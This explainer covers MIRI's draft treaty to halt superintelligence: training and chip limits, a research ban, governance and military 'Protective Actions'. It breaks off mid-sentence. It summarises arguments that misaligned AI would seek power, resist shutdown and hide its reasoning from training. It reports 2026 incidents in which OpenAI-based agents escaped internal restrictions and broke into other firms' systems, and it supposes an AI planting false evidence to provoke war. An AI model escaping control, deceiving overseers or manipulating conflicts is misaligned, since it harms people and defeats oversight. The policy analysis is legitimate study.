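# Yudkowsky and MIRI's proposed treaty to halt AI, and the charge that it would be authoritarian

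## The call to halt AI and the reasons given for it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocate an enforced international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky made this demand in a TIME article in March 2023 and repeated it, with Nate Soares, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI staff have also drafted two international agreements to put the ban into effect. Critics reply that enforcing it would require powers of surveillance and coercion close to those of a world government, and that a body with those powers would be authoritarian.

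Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught researcher who, according to Business Insider, has worked on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly a person's range of abilities) since 2001. He co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. For most of its existence, MIRI did technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Its leaders now doubt that anyone will solve that problem in time, and their case for a halt rests largely on that doubt.

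### The argument for stopping everywhere

MIRI's *The Problem*, the fullest statement of the case on the institute's website, begins with the claim that current methods of building AI may lead to superintelligence, perhaps soon. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can enlarge a system by adding chips, and AI that helps with AI research could speed up its own improvement. MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares spend little of their book on dates. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the policy site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) lists their reasons for expecting superintelligence at some point: companies plan to build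 it and would profit from it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones.

MIRI also argues that nobody can reliably set or check the goals of modern AI systems. Developers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a mathematical structure, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts them over months while it processes trillions of words. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, but no engineer can read them and predict what it will do. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals in the sense that it would keep steering toward an outcome when obstacles come up, because solving long, hard problems requires this. The chess program Stockfish does the same on the board without any feelings about winning. Training rewards behaviour, however, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution,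 which selected humans for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nutritious food but now draws them to junk food.

MIRI argues that testing does not solve this problem. Developers can safely test a system that is too weak to seize power, but its good conduct is weak evidence of what a stronger one would do with a real chance of success. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse high office by watching them play a board game. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training may only make it harder to detect. The first failure of a superintelligence could be fatal, so developers could not rely on correcting their methods afterwards, as engineers do with bridges and aircraft.

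MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people even without malice. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control, and harder to achieve if the system is switched off or altered. Humans use resources, and they could build a rival system. As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It expects a conflict with humans to go like a war between a modern army and an 11th-century one. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%", a figure based on judgement rather than a statistical model. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has at different times given a 10% chance within twenty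 years and a figure above 50%.

These claims explain why MIRI wants a halt rather than rules for developers, which make up most AI policy. A licensing scheme works only if inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, and MIRI thinks no one can. It distrusts a well-funded crash programme for the same reason: officials would have to judge which proposals were sound, and the people making them would have strong incentives to exaggerate. MIRI thinks the research could easily take several generations.

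If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, it makes no difference whether a democracy, a dictatorship, a company or an army builds it. In its shorter *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI calls the technology "a global suicide bomb" and concludes that American oversight will not suffice, even if a few close allies follow suit. Most treaties can do some good while a few states stay outside them, but by this reasoning a halt would fail if even one state outside it had the means to build superintelligence and carried on. The question of what to do about holdouts therefore arises from the start.

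Critics mostly dispute the middle steps of this argument. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On alignment, he points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, run tests and make changes, and that AI systems might speed up alignment research. On takeover, he says that better security and other AI systems acting as monitors could block many of the routes in the book's fictional scenario. On the period before superhuman AI, he sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too strong to stop. The AI company Mechanize makes the same point in an essay that S.K. reproduced with critical comments in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable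 Doom*. Mechanize also argues that training acts directly on every weight in a network, whereas evolution could act only on genes, so developers get much closer to what they train for than the analogy with evolution suggests. Kraus thinks confidence is premature on both sides, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### The TIME article of March 2023

The public call for a halt to AI began as a response to a proposal for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories at the time, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky declined to sign, and on 29 March TIME published his article "Pausing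 AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

Yudkowsky granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. He argued that a short pause would help only if someone had a plan for using it, and he saw none. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all. He also objected that the letter proposing the moratorium focused on AI that competes with humans. He thought the danger comes when AI passes human intelligence, and that a lab might pass that point without noticing.

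He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters, the computer farms where companies train the most powerful models. They would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms achieved the same result with less computation. They would track every GPU sold and immediately make multinational agreements so that the work could not move abroad. No government or military would be exempt. He considered one exception, for systems that learn only to solve problems in biology and never train on text from the internet, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters even slightly. The article also included a sentence about destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike, which started a separate dispute about the use of force.

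In a note of 31 March, Yudkowsky added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. He had written down what he believed survival would require, with little regard for what a legislature might pass. This helps to explain why the article does not specify who would set the cap, who would inspect the data centres or how anyone could appeal.

### Why the demands concern chips

Nearly everything on Yudkowsky's list concerns hardware. An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for video games. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who finds a large cluster still has to find out what its owner is using it for.

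The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 10^15 of them per second in the number format common in training. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Eight H100s running at full rated speed for a year perform about

8 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

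so they would need some eighty years to match it, and longer in practice, because real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. To finish in three months a developer would need more than 2,500 of the chips. Clusters of that size and larger need buildings, cooling and a heavy power supply, all of which are hard to hide.

Chips are also hard to make. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, followed by Google, AMD, Huawei and a few others. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes them. Three companies, in South Korea and the United States, supply most of the specialised memory. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips if they agreed to. They could not restrict the other ingredients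 of AI in the same way, because anyone can copy data and software at almost no cost, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers or countries.

This control has limits. It does little about chips that companies have already bought, which somebody would have to find and count. China is building up its own chip production with older machines. Algorithms also keep improving, so a cluster that is harmless now may become dangerous with later methods. Yudkowsky's falling cap was meant to address improving algorithms, but it would bring ever smaller computers, and therefore more owners, under control.

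### From an article to a draft treaty

MIRI turned to policy after losing hope in its own research. In April 2022, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. In January 2024 MIRI said that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and it formed a Technical Governance Team to study how states could agree on a halt and verify it. By September of that year MIRI (2024) was calling for an effective worldwide ban and, more immediately, for an "off-switch", meaning the preparations for a shutdown: a register of who has the hardware, a rule confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and an agreed chain of command. MIRI hoped that governments unwilling to accept a ban might still want the off-switch for smaller emergencies.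 In August 2025 Soares said that he was much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025).

In the book, published on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which states would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research and development that could result in superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, they would set the limit low, at about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Anyone with more than that would have to accept international monitoring. This limit is cautious, since by the calculation above, eight such chips would take most of a century to train a model that was already two years old when the book appeared. A limit this low would cover universities and small firms as well as the large AI companies.

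A first legal text accompanied the book. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, members of the US House and Senate had been asking for concrete legislative proposals, and the Technical Governance Team responded with a preliminary treaty that borrowed from earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they were not policy experts, that the draft might contain foolish mistakes, and that it suited a world whose leaders were already alarmed.

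In November, four members of the team published a longer, revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It kept the emphasis on hardware, with limits on training measured in FLOP and a system for tracking chips, and added legal prohibitions on some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states put it into force at once, but concede that new methods of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal abridgement of the report's fifty-odd pages, appeared in May 2026, and the paper was published in conference proceedings that July.

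*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book was published. The three writers note that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January, and that the book's admirers ranged from Steve Bannon to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Most of the review concerns developments in AI. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, whose hacking ability they compare to that of a nation-state. In May, agents built on OpenAI's models began to escape their restrictions inside the company and reached the internet, and in July they broke into other firms' systems. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien say the disclosure was incomplete.

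## What the draft treaty would forbid, and who would run it

The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It in September 2025 and the revised draft of November 2025 share most of their technical rules and differ mainly over who would apply them. Member states would promise not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their territory from building it, and to stop activities that bring it materially closer. Both drafts define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the detailed rules concern arithmetic operations, chips and people, which they can count. The book's annotations describe the numbers in these rules as guesses that need further study.

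### Limits on training

The treaty would require governments to prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that much compute, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceed the limit. People could keep using these models, since many developers have released their weights publicly and no authority could recall the copies. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

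Anyone could do a training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling an authority. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report their plans in advance, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. Under the September draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The November draft is stricter. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse, even if the developer were a university in a third country. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would suggest that someone had broken the ban on research.

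The authorities could grant exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Any other run over the limit would be legally presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Such an attempt can justify Protective Actions, the drafts' term for measures up to military attack.

MIRI staff would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it. They chose to limit computation, measured in FLOP, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

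### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the computers are. The drafts therefore cover every set of connected or neighbouring AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find all such clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

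The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. The drafts assume that the chips use an eight-bit number format, which doubles an H100's speed, and that they reach half of their theoretical maximum. Each chip then performs about 10^15 operations per second, and sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10^16. The time needed to reach the reporting threshold is

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 7.3 days.

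The owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could easily do a week's unreported training, but a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. Figures from Scher and colleagues show that larger clusters would get there much sooner.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
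| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the legal deadline. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster, but the appendix to the November draft allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. In that time, the owner of a hidden 99-chip cluster could finish six prohibited training runs. Large sites are easy to find. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs transmission lines that satellites can photograph. To find small clusters, the authorities would depend on compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers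 have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

An owner might also spread a run over several sites, each below the limit. Ten sets of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if they lost no time communicating. The drafts treat chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarizes forthcoming research on this problem.

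Private ownership of chips would continue. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They could install cameras, measure power consumption or repeat a sample of the declared computations elsewhere. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also describes slowing the connections between groups of chips. During a large training run, these groups process different data and must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, so slow connections would make such runs impractical unless developers learned to train with less communication. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires much less exchange. Governments could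 negotiate less intrusive checks for military and intelligence sites. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about a site, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The authorities would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally buy chips from one another, but would need specific approval to buy chipmaking machines, because a country could otherwise join, build up an industry and then leave. Non-members would normally get neither. The November draft adds powers for the governing council to cap the world's annual production of AI chips and for inspectors to require a mechanism that lets the council disable chips remotely.

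### The ban on research

Under the September draft, Restricted Research includes any improvement in training methods that would make advanced models more capable or AI more efficient to develop or use. It also includes methods for training across many sites or on consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Officials would classify each activity as either Banned or Controlled, and governments would have to monitor Controlled activities. Member states could not conduct or permit Banned research, or assist it through funding, teaching or publishing. Under this wording, a university lecture on a new, more efficient way to train language models could be unlawful.

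Scher and colleagues narrowed the definition in November. Their draft restricts improvements to general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to reach it. It expressly allows work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Officials would still decide what counts as significant, and they could change the categories later.

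Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The international body could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in neighbouring fields, track their employment, and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI laboratories. The September draft also allows it to monitor researchers' "whereabouts". The November draft drops that word and lets a researcher's home government supervise the interviews. Its commentary on penalties is also milder. The September commentary offers as a possible template the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which disclosing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could carry the death penalty. The November commentary mentions fines and imprisonment under the same act, and adds that the precedent might not apply directly. Both drafts suggest that states consider treating the deliberate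 pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The number of people affected depends on how far the monitoring extends. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the leading hardware companies employ roughly a million. The drafts cite a precedent for following scientists' careers, a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful jobs. That centre mainly offered work, whereas the drafts also provide for punishment. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the First Amendment.

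Anyone who reports forbidden AI work or falsified declarations in good faith would be protected against dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, as would relatives and associates who help or are at risk. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports, and member states would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Neither draft, however, gives researchers an international court in which to contest how their work is classified.

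### Why MIRI wants to stop research as well

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 H100-equivalents after one, two and three years.

According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. With threefold gains each year, the limit would fall to the level of one home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. A single invention can speed this up. Ho and others credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, and another saving of that size would take the limit from 16 chips to about two. The cap on training would have the same problem.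 After three years of threefold annual gains, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25.

MIRI wants to ban research in order to slow this process. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see monitoring home computers as the alternative. They doubt that anyone could do it, and write that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so".

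The research ban would have to work very well, because the halt might last for decades. To keep the limit above one H100 for twenty years, algorithms could improve by no more than about 15% a year, since 1.15^20 is roughly 16. Progress would surely slow under a treaty, because the historical rate comes from a large, well-funded field whose members publish freely and have plenty of chips for experiments. It is much less certain that progress would slow that much. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points, since a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. If research continued despite the ban, the authorities would have to either extend surveillance to ever smaller machines or accept that they could no longer enforce the halt.

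### Who would decide

The September draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the bodies that oversee nuclear energy and chemical weapons. Every member state has one vote in a conference that sets general policy and the budget. A council of 15 makes most of the important decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms. No state has a veto, so the other members could outvote the United States or China even on an inspection of its own sites. Ten members make a quorum and a simple majority of those voting settles most questions, so six votes could be enough to change the training limits. The council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss the director-general, who runs the technical staff, or to grant exemptions from the limits.

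Scher and colleagues replaced this in November with a council of two members, the United States and China, which could add others later. The council acts only by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either government can veto its decisions. Other countries can join debates if invited but have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who holds power over AI and that fewer members can adapt the rules faster. Under either draft, Taiwan would accept inspections and declare itself bound without formally joining, so it would have no vote despite its central role in chip production.

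Consensus also makes the treaty harder to enforce against its two strongest members. Each draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. In the November version the council must agree to each inspection, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft has both governments use their own intelligence services to verify compliance and gives them all the information the technical body collects. Any other member would have to accept an inspection that the two had agreed on, although it could object to particular inspectors.

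Both drafts give the director-general emergency power to change the training limits, the size of the clusters covered or the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A new algorithm might justify such speed, but one official could outlaw a previously lawful activity for a month. Neither draft forbids the director-general from reissuing the order when it lapses. The council's main safeguard is its power to dismiss the director-general, and in the November draft any council member can also veto the order.

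Under the September draft, any member state can block an amendment to the main text, although the council can change definitions and thresholds by majority vote. Under the November draft, the United States and China can amend the entire agreement between themselves. Other members may send suggestions, which the council can ignore. A country could therefore join on one set of terms and later be bound by another, and its only remedy would be to withdraw.

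Both drafts let a state withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a formula from earlier arms treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling every covered cluster, along with equipment such as the machines that make advanced chips. Advanced chips are defined as any made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which would include many ordinary processors as well as AI chips. A departing country could therefore lose much of its semiconductor industry, and it would remain open to Protective Actions if it then tried to build superintelligence. MIRI staff acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found, but they want them because a state could otherwise accumulate chips as a member and start a race on the day it left.

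The treaty has no end date, and neither draft includes a procedure for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a several-year record of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

### Does the design still fit in late 2026?

Both drafts assume that the AI systems of 2025 were safe to run. Scher said in August 2025 that banning large training runs while allowing inference suited a world where, as far as Scher knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. According to the September annotations, existing systems also did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. In November, Scher and colleagues wrote that if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm in use, or automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control inference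 too, which "would require more invasive measures".

That assumption is much weaker now. Mythos's hacking ability and the July break-ins by agents built on OpenAI's models came from finished models, which the limits on training would not affect. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

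AI's research ability is the more serious problem for the treaty. A model that discovers better training methods does the work the research ban is meant to prevent, and interviews with human researchers would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to find out what people were asking their models to do, which Scher calls "a much harder problem". Some AI companies already screen users' requests for signs of work on biological weapons, but this screening probably doesn't catch everything, according to the September annotations. People can also run openly released models on clusters too small for the treaty to cover.

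The cap on training would still prevent developers from building larger models, but a treaty that took effect now would leave the models of 2026 in use. According to MIRI's summary, about thirty models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, over ten times the permitted amount. The authorities could respond by enforcing the rule that owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Applied strictly to inference, that rule could shut down many of the services the drafts promise to preserve.

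MIRI has kept the agreement's main terms in later presentations. The May 2026 summary repeats the thresholds, and in the July conference version Scher and colleagues still judged that the agreement would be sufficient if adopted at once. The Technical Governance Team has continued to work on the difficulties, and in August and September 2026 MIRI published posts on how the growing use of computation at inference affects training limits and on how to verify what chips are doing. Neither is a new draft of the agreement.

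## Using force against countries that keep building

If a halt fails as soon as one capable country ignores it, its supporters have to decide how to respond to one that does. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a large GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

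Some readers misread this as a call for nuclear attack. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. In a note of 31 March 2023 he explained that he meant a conventional strike on the data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, so that any nuclear exchange would begin with the owner's retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. As a reader pointed out under his later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he had been less careful in a podcast interview shortly before the article, when he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later withdrew the remark.

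Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce the threat in advance because wars can start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. If the allies would attack a Russian data centre, he argued, Russia needed to know that, even if the allies were wrong about AI. He conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and called an alliance that declares it will strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". But he thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible.

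### Objections to the threat

Critics objected in 2023 that a nuclear power would not give in to threats of force. If China threatened to bomb American data centres unless the United States closed its AI laboratories, a president who complied would invite more demands. The United States would more likely refuse, hide its data centres and speed up its research. China would then have to back down or attack a nuclear power. A treaty with many members would make the threat stronger, but a nuclear power outside it would have much the same reasons to refuse.

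The size of the danger matters too. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters thought the threat made sense for someone who considered extinction almost certain, but not for someone who put the risk below 20%. Others replied that even a 15% risk would make AI far more frightening than nuclear war. One critic asked how likely nuclear war would be after an American strike on a Chinese data centre, and how much of the AI risk the strike would remove. These are the right numbers to compare. On a simple count of harms, a strike is worth it only if

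(cut in extinction risk) × (harm of extinction) > (added risk of nuclear war) × (harm of nuclear war).

Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and extinction is twice as bad as nuclear war. To be justified, the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Few single training runs would carry that much risk. Supporters can answer that extinction is much more than twice as bad, because it also rules out all future generations, and that a strike also helps keep the ban credible. One commenter compared the threat to NATO's promise to defend its members. Losing one country would be less bad than a global nuclear war, but the alliance accepts some risk of war to deter invasion.

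The same commenter doubted that NATO would have the authority to threaten China over its data centres, or that NATO and China together could legitimately threaten Russia. Another argued that attacking a country that never signed the treaty is not enforcing the treaty. A defender of the article replied that a country openly violating the ban on biological weapons might also face military action, and that smaller countries would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions before force was used.

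The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the critics. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, but no coalition bombed any of the four countries to enforce the treaty. The annotations in *If Anyone Builds It* treat this history as a reason for stronger enforcement, but the cases also give little reason to think governments would carry out the threat against a nuclear power.

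### What Article XII would permit

Both MIRI drafts make the threat a legal power in an article called "Protective Actions". The drafters acknowledge that similar treaties often leave such threats unstated, but they spell theirs out because they think clear consequences deter better, and because a written rule can also set limits.

A member may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main rules, or is about to. Those rules cover chips, chip factories and research as well as training. The member can act without anyone's approval against another member, a country that never joined or one that has left.

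The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the member must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage AI development through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the threat from AI as a pretext to take territory or resources or overthrow a government.

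The attacker must publish a statement when it begins, or as soon as security permits. It must explain the purpose, name the targets and set out the conditions under which the attacker promises to stop. The operation must end when the treaty's technical authorities certify that the dangerous work has stopped, when they verify that the equipment has been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

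The treaty's executive council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions, require the attacker to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues kept nearly all of this but moved the review to the council of the United States and China, which no longer has to report to the other members. Either country could block a finding against its own attack, but a smaller country that misused the power could not.

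### A nuclear-armed country outside the treaty

Suppose a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty begins a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model released in 2025, used about that much compute. With 2025 methods, such a run would therefore be very unlikely to produce a superintelligence. But the drafts presume that any unauthorised run over the limit is meant to produce one, so a member would need evidence only of the run's size.

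The member itself would judge that evidence. Satellite images would not show what the chips were doing, so it would have to rely on intercepted communications, informants or hacking, and any of these could mislead it. A rival government could plant false evidence to provoke an attack, and a misaligned AI could do the same if it expected to benefit from a war between its opponents.

Time would be short. At the chip speed the drafts assume, the run would take:

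| H100-equivalents | Time to 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 5.8 days |
| 100,000 | 14 hours |

Sanctions might have some effect in two months, but hardly in six days. A member facing a cluster of 10,000 chips could plausibly call the situation time-sensitive and attack at once. The requirement to try other measures first would therefore give the least protection to the countries with the most chips, which may also be the best able to retaliate. Members could avoid some of this pressure by finding the site during construction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem. If governments destroyed existing chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the drafts leave the chips and factories in place so that people can go on using AI.

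Treaty members promise not to obstruct or punish a justified attack, but they do not promise to defend the attacker if the target country retaliates. That country never agreed to refrain from reprisals, and would say that it was defending itself against an armed attack. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky discusses a similar case involving North Korea, which he says is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. He wants diplomats to tell its government that the United States and China are terrified, and that conventional weapons will destroy its data centre unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them", and he would take the risk. This reasoning is less reassuring for Russia, which could destroy its attackers in return, so they might back down instead.

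### Pre-emptive force under the UN Charter

The drafts base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence preserved in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and add that superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. This stretches the law a long way, because Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The two accepted exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

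Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack begins. Those who support such a right usually rely on a standard from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed an American steamer. The standard requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a UN high-level panel on threats to international security accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but concluded that states should take the case for force against more distant dangers to the Security Council.

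A training run is not an armed attack, and its owner may not intend to harm anyone. MIRI's supporters could argue that the danger is imminent in a different sense, because the training run may be the last chance to prevent the harm. Some lawyers accept this "last chance" argument for nuclear weapons or terrorism, but many states reject it because it would let governments attack based on a prediction.

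A treaty would not make it lawful to strike a country that had not joined, even if the signatories promised not to complain. A treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not accepted it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter override their other agreements. A Security Council resolution could make a strike lawful, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. Three of them, the United States, China and Russia, are among the countries it would be most dangerous to threaten with a strike.

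The precedents that Yudkowsky and the drafts cite show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. They are much weaker evidence that the law allows it:

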